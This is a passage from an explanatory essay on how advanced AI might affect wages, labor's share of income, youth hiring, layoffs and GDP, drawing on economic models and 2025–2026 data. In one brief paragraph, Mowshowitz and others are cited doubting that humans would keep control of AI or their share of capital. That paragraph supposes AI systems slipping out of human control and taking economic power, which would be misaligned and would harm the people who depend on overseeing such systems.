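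With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and the terms inside the brackets are 0.5 × √4 = 1 for capital and 0.5 × √1 = 0.5 for labor. They add up to 1.5, and squaring that gives an output of 2.25. Labor's share is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 percent, which makes its income 0.75. The same calculation for other elasticities gives:

| Elasticity | Output | Labor share | Labor income | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
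| Before capital grows (any elasticity) | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 80% | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 33% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2.50 | 20% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When capital can't easily replace labor, the owners of capital lose income by accumulating more of it. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, four machines together earn less than one did, because there aren't enough people to run them. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase in machines cuts labor's share of income by a third, but labor's total income still rises by half.

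More capital never lowers wages in this formula. Even if capital is a perfect substitute for labor, labor's income stays at 0.50. Wages fall only when capital takes over tasks that labor did, which changes the weights. Giving accountants faster computers adds capital, but having AI keep the books raises *a*, which Autor and Kausik describe as capital's share of tasks. If the elasticity is 2, capital is 4 and *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, output increases from 2.25 to 3.24, but labor's income drops from 0.75 to 0.36. Taking over tasks doesn't always lower wages, because with enough capital the gain in productivity can outweigh the loss of tasks.

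Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI from other capital, such as buildings and equipment, and finds that more AI lowers labor's share whenever the elasticity between labor and AI is above 1. More AI lowers wages only if that elasticity is above about 3.03, which is 1 divided by the 33 percent share that Yango assigns to physical capital. Between 1 and 3.03, wages rise while labor's share falls.

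Yango assumes an elasticity of 2. At that value, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, and cuts labor's share by 1.03 percent, or about half a percentage point. The wage gain is the productivity effect of 1.38 minus the displacement effect of 1.03. Above an elasticity of 3.03, AI replaces labor so closely that adding more of it lowers wages, much as crowding more workers into the same buildings would. Yango's calculation holds physical capital fixed. In practice investors would build more, which would soften the fall in wages.

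Yango considers an elasticity high enough to reduce wages "empirically implausible", because the estimates he cites run from about 0.4 to 1.3. Autor and Kausik's estimate for the United States is 0.92. But Yango also says that direct estimates for AI are scarce. The figures he relies on measure how well earlier kinds of capital replaced people, so they can't rule out Altman's suggestion that AI will replace people much more easily.

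### If machines can do everything

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats wages as the result of a race between automation and investment in capital. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and technology automates increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse when automation reaches it. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

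Korinek and Suh add that both workers and owners of capital may gain if AI also speeds up innovation, but that wages fall further if growth is limited by a resource in fixed supply. The wage collapse doesn't contradict Restrepo's result that total wages end up above their starting point, because wages may rise a great deal before they collapse.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) looks at who gets the income afterward. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because hammers lost value when there weren't enough hands to use them, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that capital has not easily replaced labor in the United States.

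They argue that full automation would end this correction because robots would stay useful however many there were. Capital's share of income would rise to 100 percent and go to whoever owned the capital. They note that the wealthiest tenth of American households already own 93 percent of the public shares held by households. They allow that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising capital share is very different from a share of 100 percent. Capital's share of income might rise from 30 or 40 percent to 60 or 70 and stop there. For it to reach 100 percent while workers still earn something, capital must keep growing without limit. Its return must therefore always cover depreciation plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers want for postponing spending. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30 percent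 of their value each year. At that rate, a GPU would have to earn about 33 to 35 percent a year, however many GPUs there were.

This is a good objection to a labor share of zero, but it gives workers little protection. GPUs lose value largely because newer ones do more for the same money. This hurts owners of old GPUs, but it also makes computing cheaper, which lowers the ceiling on wages.

Albrecht is also wrong that labor becomes worthless at any level of capital if capital is a perfect substitute for it. In the table above, labor's income stays at 0.50 in that case, and its share approaches zero only as capital grows. Altman's claim doesn't require a share of zero, since a fall from the current 53 percent, on the BLS measure, to 30 percent would change the balance enough.

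Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows if people keep control of AI and property rights survive, but he doubts both conditions. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI so capable would still obey today's property laws, and he agrees with the researcher Jan Kulveit that the human share of capital would go to zero. In that case, workers and the human owners of capital would both lose the contest Altman described.

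### Jobs in which customers want a person

The most hopeful answer to the argument is that some customers want a human to do the work. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still watch humans play. If machines make everything else cheap, customers might spend a growing share of their income on live performance, care and hospitality. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In the production function, it corresponds to an elasticity below 1, where labor's share rises as capital grows.

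Trammell and Patel reply that machines don't have to replace every such job. Customers only have to see the machine's version as a reasonable substitute, so that they don't shift their spending toward people as machine-made services become plentiful. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch.

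Restrepo's example is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weaker for a wedding singer or a football match. His result that labor's share goes to zero assumes that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work. If customers refuse a machine at any price, the wage ceiling for that work disappears, and labor's earnings depend on how much people choose to spend on each other's work.

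That amount would have to be very large to replace the income workers lost to AI. Even if such services attracted 30 percent of all spending, and all of that money went to the people providing them, labor's share would still be far below its present level. Displaced clerks and programmers would also have to be good at the work, and their arrival would lower wages for it. These jobs could provide many people with a decent living, but they're unlikely to keep labor's share where it is.

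### High wages without bargaining power

Good wages would not restore the balance that Altman described if owners no longer needed workers. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, while in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". Workers in that economy may earn more than people did before AGI, but a strike would do little harm to the owners of compute.

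Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could still keep some power, because power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being needed for production. They believe democracy can survive full automation if people make a deliberate effort to preserve it. Mowshowitz doubts that voters would keep control once they were no longer a source of economic or military strength. This disagreement is about politics, so estimates of the elasticity of substitution cannot settle it.

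## What the data show about jobs, layoffs and labor's share

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.7 percent of nonfarm business output as pay and benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947. When Altman spoke in March, the newest figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was 53.8 percent, for the last quarter of 2025, then also a record low.

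### A decline older than generative AI

Labor's share was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed. The ratio of an index of labor costs per unit of output to an index of output prices moves with labor's share, so it can be used to estimate how much of the fall came before AI. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for August 2026, this ratio for all business is about 6 percent lower than in 2017, which implies a 2017 share of roughly 56.5 percent.

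| Period | US labor share |
|---|---|
| Early 1950s | about 65% |
| 2017 (calculated) | about 56.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, as first published | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026, as Indeed reported it | 54.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, as first published | 52.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

About two thirds of the decline in the U.S. labor share had happened five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share also fell in most countries over the four decades before 2014. Generative AI can't have caused these earlier declines, and whatever did may still be lowering labor's share.

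The small rise at the start of 2026, from 53.8 to 54.1 percent, probably isn't real. Each figure was a record low when it was published, which is possible only if the bureau revised its earlier figures upward in between. Differences of a few tenths of a point between releases therefore mean little.

AI could still explain the most recent part of the fall, but the productivity and price data fit that explanation less well than the timing does. By the same calculation, labor's share stayed close to 55 percent from early 2024 to mid-2025 and then lost nearly two points in a year. If machines were taking over people's work, output per hour should have jumped. According to the August figures, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Hourly pay grew at 2.7 percent, while the prices businesses received for their output rose at 7 percent. Even with no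 productivity growth, that gap between pay and prices would have cut labor's share by about half a percentage point in three months, and pay can fall behind inflation without any new technology.

The third quarter looks more like what AI might produce. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked didn't change. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4 percent, close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

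AI could also lower labor's share without replacing any workers. When companies rush to build data centers, the firms that sell them chips make large profits, which count toward output but not toward workers' pay. This fall could reverse if the building boom ended.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment comes from data held by the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and split them into fifths.

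Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. If each group started with 100 jobs, the first would now have 89, which is 19 percent below the second group's 110. That 19 percent gap is the study's headline figure. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost a job.

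Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers came from hiring, not from employers pushing people out. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

To get closer to a cause, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. In some requests people hand a task over to Claude, and in others they get help with a task they are still doing. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude for help. One possible reason is that models handle written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer,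 better than what people learn on the job.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) have a different explanation. In the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, they blame the steep rise in interest rates, which happened at about the same time as the spread of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar exposure to interest rates, and did the same for other possible causes:

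| What the comparison holds constant | Employment change at ages 22–25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, working from home and college share | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after they peaked, so they look like a weak explanation for it. Education is a stronger one. Holding it constant halves the gap, and the last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The job market may be bad for graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn in college, holding education constant removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

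Employment trends in exposed and unexposed jobs also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect. The pattern by age and type of use suggests that AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

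### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

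However, contract terminations also fell, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. A firm can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer people leave. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and each year 20 leave and 20 arrive. If only 12 leave the next year, the firm can hire 12 and still have 100. Its hiring has dropped 40 percent with no loss of jobs, but graduates looking for a first job have fewer openings.

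Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, the news site Head Topics reported in November 2026. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general hiring slump. Such a slump would hurt young people most because they depend on new openings.

A general slump could even produce a gap between exposed and unexposed jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and need to be hired at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possibility, but they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Those findings are good evidence against this explanation for the American data, but they don't show what happened in Canada.

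### Why unemployment has not moved

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with a May 2025 warning by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

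McCrory pointed out that unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, with about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. These figures show that nothing on the scale Amodei described had begun, but they don't refute him, because his five years run until 2030.

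McCrory and the Stanford researchers can both be right, because they count different people:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees by age and occupation, US | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind; no widespread job losses |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Hires, terminations and firms' total employment, France | Youth hires fell more in exposed jobs; no clear difference in total employment |
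| Statistics Canada | Hiring, Canada | No broad evidence of a substantial AI effect |
| McCrory | Unemployment by occupation, US | No relative rise in exposed jobs |

The affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole gap and no one affected found other work, employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2 percent lower. In practice, some took other jobs or stayed in school.

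Unemployment figures by occupation also miss people who have never had a job, including graduates looking for their first one, because government statisticians assign the unemployed to the occupation of their last job. A study that Anthropic published in March fits this explanation. According to *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026), the study found no systematic rise in unemployment but did find that AI was changing how young people enter some professions.

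It's unclear from company surveys whether larger job losses are coming. The Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area manufacturing and services firms that use AI more tend to expect faster employment growth. But growth may explain the AI use, since growing firms may find it easier to spend money on AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) describe a survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the following three years.

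### OpenAI's map of jobs

OpenAI published its own assessment in April 2026, six weeks after Altman's remarks. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers 921 occupations with about 148 million US jobs, and asks three questions about each occupation:

1. Can AI do a meaningful share of the tasks?
2. Is a person still central to delivering the work, supervising it or taking responsibility for it?
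3. If AI makes the service cheaper, will customers buy enough more of it to keep people employed?

The third question is how elastic demand is. Suppose AI cuts both the price of a service and the labor needed per unit by 10 percent. If customers then buy 15 percent more, the industry needs 3.5 percent more labor. If they buy only 3 percent more, it needs about 7 percent less.

| Category | Share of jobs | Jobs, approximately | OpenAI's examples |
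|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 27 million | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 36 million | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 18 million | Tutors, counselors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

Richmond (2026) says in the full report, *The AI jobs transition framework*, that jobs in the "reorganize" category "may see declining employment", because demand won't grow enough to make up for what each worker can now produce. OpenAI therefore sees pressure toward fewer workers in both these occupations and those at higher automation risk, which together account for 42 percent of US jobs. That is consistent with Altman's phrase "many of our current jobs". OpenAI says that the categories are not forecasts of job losses, and they include no estimate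 of how many jobs would be lost or when.

The inputs are also rough. Richmond had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, estimate how necessary a person is in each occupation and how demand would respond to a 10 percent price cut over two to three years. Some of its estimates are close to published ones, but for most occupations there is nothing to check them against. The job categories depend heavily on these estimates. For example, Richmond lists software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, which should put them in the growing category, but OpenAI's web page gives them as an example of jobs that will reorganize.

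Richmond tested the framework against records of what people use ChatGPT for. Use was about three times as high in the jobs at most risk of automation as in those facing less immediate pressure. This supports the idea that people already use AI for tasks in those jobs, but not that employers need fewer workers as a result. Unemployment data don't support that so far either. OpenAI acknowledges that since early 2024 unemployment has risen more in some less exposed occupations than in those at greatest risk, which fits McCrory's finding.

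### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*AI washing* means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. A company may prefer this explanation because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak sales or too much hiring. In February 2026 Altman warned that, in Lichtenberg's words, "some companies" were doing this. At the summit in March, he broadened the claim to "almost every company that does layoffs".

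The usual count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts US employers announced and records the reasons they gave. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) attributes 54,694 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) puts total cuts for that period at 1,170,821. The figures for March 2026 come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) and those for May from CME Group (2026).

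| Period | Announced cuts | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 8.8% |
| March 2026 | about 61,000 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |

Altman's claim was wrong if taken literally. In the month he made it, employers gave reasons other than AI for three quarters of the cuts. Challenger counts jobs, not companies, so the share of companies that blamed AI could be higher or lower than a quarter, but it would have to be much higher to reach "almost every". He was right that employers were blaming AI more often. It was the most common reason in both March and May, after accounting for less than 5 percent of cuts the year before.

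These figures record the reasons employers gave, so they can't show whether AI actually caused the layoffs. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that, excluding the federal government's layoffs of early 2025, announced cuts in 2026 were closely following the previous year's pattern. If companies were cutting about as many jobs as before but blaming AI for far more of them, some were probably giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. But AI could also have begun to replace workers as other reasons for layoffs became less common.

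Payroll data provide a better check. If AI had caused a wave of layoffs, departures from exposed jobs should have risen, but in the ADP sample, departures of young workers fell at least as much in those jobs as in others. The sample includes only firms that survived throughout the period, and its data end in June 2026, soon after the jump in AI-related announcements, so it could miss a recent change. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that suggests higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California.

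Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) think the first layoffs attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and information technology, but that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. This view is close to Altman's February warning and more believable than what he said in March.

Even if AI did cause every layoff attributed to it, the number would be small. American employers announced 397,755 job cuts for all reasons in the first five months of 2026, about 0.3 percent of the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's framework. The layoffs so far are too few, and their causes too uncertain, to support Altman's warning about the GPU, which therefore depends on what AI may do later.

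### Pay and bargaining power

Altman's remarks were about power, but most of these studies measure employment. If the mere option of using AI were already holding wages down, pay should be weakening in occupations exposed to AI, even where employment holds up. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the reverse, with changes in the number of young employees but not in base pay.

This is only weak evidence that workers' power is intact. In their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that base pay leaves out bonuses, shares and other variable pay, which employers can cut more easily than salaries. Employers also rarely lower current employees' salaries. Hiring fewer junior staff is an easier way to spend less on them, so pay may be one of the last things to change.

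In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay in nonfarm business rose 0.7 percent, while productivity rose 2.4 percent. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the same period, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Capital did better than labor, but these economy-wide figures don't separate companies that use AI from companies that raised their prices.

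Computer programming is the industry where the data most closely link AI to the division of income. France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in the industry has fallen over the past two years in both the United States and France, while its value added has kept rising. Labor's share of the industry's income must have fallen unless pay per worker rose as fast as value added per worker. But this is only one industry, and the one where AI models are most useful, so others may not follow the same pattern.

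The slowdown in hiring may matter more for workers' bargaining power than layoffs. When other employers stop hiring, workers have worse alternatives and can't bargain for as high a wage. In the ADP data, hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure to AI, as one would expect if workers were staying because they had fewer places to go. Both have fallen even in jobs that AI hardly affects, so AI can't be the whole reason.

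OpenAI's *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026) matched the company's job categories with a survey of 5,060 people. It reports that workers in the jobs at highest risk were no more worried about losing them than most other workers, but they did want more control over how their employers use AI. That preference doesn't show how much control they had, and the survey can't show whether workers had less influence than before.

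## Abundance, cheap intelligence and shrinking GDP

At the summit, Altman repeated the line that almost nothing people know about managing scarcity helps with managing abundance. That overstates the change. AI could make many things plentiful, but others would stay scarce, and people would still need markets, property law and taxes to manage those. The main issue for workers is who would own the scarce things.

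### What would stay scarce

AI would first make products and services that consist mostly of thinking and writing cheap, including software, legal drafting and routine advice. Capable robots would do the same for most manufactured goods. But selling something abundant is not a reliable way to get rich. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas points out that about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the savings on other things. Light is a more extreme case. Imas writes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that its real price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s, and lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

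Income tends to move toward whatever is still hard to get more of:

| What stays scarce | Why AI doesn't make it plentiful | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|
| Land where people want to live | Nobody can make more of it | Landowners |
| Energy | Power plants and transmission lines take years to build | Owners of plants, grids and fuel |
| Chips | Few factories can make the best ones | Chipmakers and data center owners |
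| Status | A thing confers it only if others can't have it | Owners of famous brands, addresses and artworks |
| Human attention | A person has only so many hours | People who work directly with others, and companies that sell advertising |

Only the last row involves paying large numbers of people to work, and Imas is hopeful about it. In experiments he ran with a colleague, people would pay roughly twice as much for something once they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. In another experiment, being the only copy raised the value of an art print by 44 percent if a person made it and by 21 percent if it was made with AI. Imas expects people to spend more on work they value because a human does it, including teaching, nursing and hospitality. He doesn't claim that labor will keep its share of income, and he grants that a great deal of income may go to land, energy and compute.

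Philip Trammell disagreed with him in an interview with Patel. He said a Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that once everyone had enough yurts, yogurt and horses, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. This objection is strong because AI would probably speed up invention.

Spending on compute could shrink as a share of the economy, as spending on light did. Patel noted that this share has been falling even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold. For now, though, compute is scarce. He said an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, costs more to rent than three years ago because smarter models have made an hour on it more valuable.

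Altman spent much of the summit interview on scarcity too. He said he was "hoping for a miracle" in how much work models can do per watt, which would give the industry time to build more power plants. He also expects the science behind AI to become common knowledge that will "fit on a T-shirt", and thinks companies may differ most in how much infrastructure they have. If he is right, more of the income from AI will go to the owners of compute than to the people who understand AI best.

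Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has gone further than Altman. In *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes him asking why anyone should focus on efficiency if "extreme abundance" removes the need for it. But wasting land, power or chips would still leave people with less of everything that depends on them.

Altman's case is stronger on wages. Most people get their share of scarce goods by selling their labor, which works because labor is scarce too. Someone whose work AI can do for pennies still has to pay rent for land that is as scarce as ever.

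### "Too cheap to meter" and the meter

Altman called "too cheap to meter" an old phrase from the energy industry that "didn't quite work". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, coined it in a 1954 speech to science writers, according to *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics of nuclear power made it a catchphrase. In 2003 Donald Hintz, the chairman of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, complained that it had "plagued" the industry, and argued that Strauss had meant fusion, not the fission that nuclear plants use. Wellock suggests that Strauss may have thought he could speculate as a private person and that his remarks would be remembered that way.

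Electricity customers have to pay for power plants and lines as well as fuel, so cheap fuel alone was never enough to make electricity free. AI customers likewise have to pay for chips and data centers. A seller can stop metering only when each extra use costs so little that measuring it isn't worth the trouble.

Altman described intelligence both as too cheap to meter and as something sold on a meter, like water or electricity. Both could come true for different uses. A question about a recipe may cost so little to answer that OpenAI can cover it with a subscription or with advertising, which Altman mentioned as one of the company's new business models. A drug company that runs a model for weeks on one problem would pay by the token. Still, a company that depends on selling tokens has a reason to keep charging by usage.

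To show how fast costs are falling, Altman compared GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's latest model, with o1, its first reasoning model, which he said had come out 16 months earlier. He said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about 1,000-fold, but added that he might be a little off on the dates. That would mean the cost halved about every seven weeks. He didn't name the problem or say whether he meant OpenAI's costs or its customers' prices, so the figure is hard to check.

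The 1,000-fold figure also refers to the cost of solving the same problem. A problem that once cost $100 would now cost 10 cents, but a customer who then runs 2,000 such problems pays $200, twice the original bill.

### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Altman wanted to flood the market with compute because he thought that if it were scarce, it would go to the rich or have to be rationed. Whether more compute helps everyone else depends on who sells it.

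Suppose 100 rich customers would each pay up to $50 for an hour of computing, and 900 others would each pay up to $5. An hour costs $2 to supply, including the chips.

| Supply | Price | Customers served | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 80 hours exist | $50 | 80 | $3,840 | $0 |
| One seller can supply any amount | $50 | 100 | $4,800 | $0 |
| Competing sellers can supply any amount | $2 | 1,000 | $0 | $7,500 |

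In the top row, the rich get all the compute, as Altman warned, and the owners get all the benefit. But removing the shortage doesn't help if only one company can sell. That company could earn $3,000 by serving everyone at $5, but it earns $4,800 by charging $50 and serving 900 fewer people. Customers gain only when sellers also compete, a condition Altman left out of his argument for flooding the market.

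Users and chip owners both seem to be gaining at present. If Altman's 1,000-fold figure is even roughly right, users are getting far more for their money. Rising rents on older chips benefit their owners. Workers' interests differ from those of both groups, because plentiful compute also lowers the maximum pay of anyone it can replace.

A lack of competition could even shrink the economy. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes a model economy with no competition in either product or labor markets, in which AI raises productivity but companies produce less. That would be a real fall in output, leaving people with less to consume, whereas Altman had a better outcome in mind.

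### Whether life can improve while GDP falls

Altman imagined life continuing to improve while GDP falls. Whether that is possible depends on which GDP he meant. *Nominal GDP* values a country's output at current prices. *Real GDP* removes the effect of price changes, and is the measure used in most headlines about growth and recession.

Take an economy that produces only haircuts and legal advice, in which AI cuts the price of advice by 90 percent:

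| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Haircuts | 100 at $10 = $1,000 | 100 at $10 = $1,000 |
| Legal advice | 100 hours at $10 = $1,000 | 500 hours at $1 = $500 |
| Nominal GDP | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Nominal GDP falls by a quarter, although people get as many haircuts as before and five times as much advice. To calculate real GDP, statisticians value the output of both periods at the same prices. At the old prices, the new output is worth $6,000 and the old output $2,000, so production has tripled. At the new prices, the new output is worth $1,500 and the old output $1,100, so production has risen only 36 percent. The *Fisher index*, which the US government uses, is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

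√(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02

Real GDP roughly doubles. Altman's claim is therefore wrong about real GDP if the cause is falling prices, and possible for nominal GDP.

Even nominal GDP doesn't necessarily fall when a service gets cheaper. If the lower price had led people to use more than 1,000 hours of advice, they would have spent more on it than before. Altman expects demand for tokens to keep climbing, which would raise nominal GDP.

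The people in the example also don't spend the $500 they save on advice. If they spent it on more or better haircuts, nominal GDP would stay at $2,000. Central banks try to keep prices rising slowly, so they would cut interest rates to encourage such spending. A very long deflation would mean they had failed to prevent it or had chosen to allow it. There was no sign of one in the second quarter of 2026, when the prices American businesses received were rising at an annual rate of 7 percent.

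Altman's argument is stronger when services are free. Suppose people stop buying legal advice and get 500 hours of it from a free chatbot instead. Statisticians now record only the 100 haircuts. Nominal GDP falls to $1,000, and because no recorded price has changed, real GDP also falls by half. Yet people have five times as much advice as before. Imas, citing work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Avi Collis, makes the same general point that people can be better off while GDP shrinks if the gains never enter the accounts.

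This version of the claim holds, but probably not for the "very long period of time" that Altman imagined. Real GDP stays down only if the lawyers find no other paid work. Otherwise they produce something else, and people have $1,000 to spend on it. The claim also applies only to unmetered intelligence. If OpenAI sells tokens like electricity, statisticians can count the sales.

So GDP may well understate the benefits of AI, and it could fall for a while as people swap paid services for free ones. But that doesn't mean everyone is better off, since the lawyers in both versions of the example have lost most or all of their income.

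### The Citrini scenario

In his report on the summit, Lichtenberg wrote that Altman's remarks about deflation echoed a viral essay about economic collapse, which the investment research firm Citrini Research had published 17 days before the summit. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. The firm called this "a scenario, not a prediction".

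In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The AI improves, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy still more AI to protect their profits. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

At first the economy looks healthy, with nominal GDP and productivity growing quickly. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". The owners of compute get rich while real wages stall. Labor's share of GDP drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. By mid-2027 real GDP is shrinking too.

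In the story, the slump is worse than one would expect from the number of layoffs. The top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Many of these workers also have mortgages they could afford only on their old salaries, and investors have lent heavily to software companies that AI is now undercutting.

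Altman and Citrini both described deflation, but Altman imagined people living better than GDP would suggest and Citrini imagined them living worse. Lichtenberg's comparison obscures this difference.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay, which it called "a self-published work of fiction", had helped push share prices down that week. Citrini imagined about 1.7 unemployed people for every job opening by October 2026, but the actual figure in June was about one.

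### Economists' replies

The simplest reply is that ghost GDP can't exist. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If labor's share falls by ten points, capital owners receive that money and either spend or save it. Their savings can pay for investment, and in Citrini's own story companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

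In one of Citrini's examples, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The workers have lost $30 million. The AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and if the company's sales hold up, its owners have gained the other $15 million. Total spending falls if the suppliers and owners don't spend their gains.

Albrecht is right that output equals income by definition, but that doesn't rule out a slump, because the two are also equal in a depression. His better argument is that cheaper services leave customers with more money for other things, which gives the loop the brake that Citrini says it lacks.

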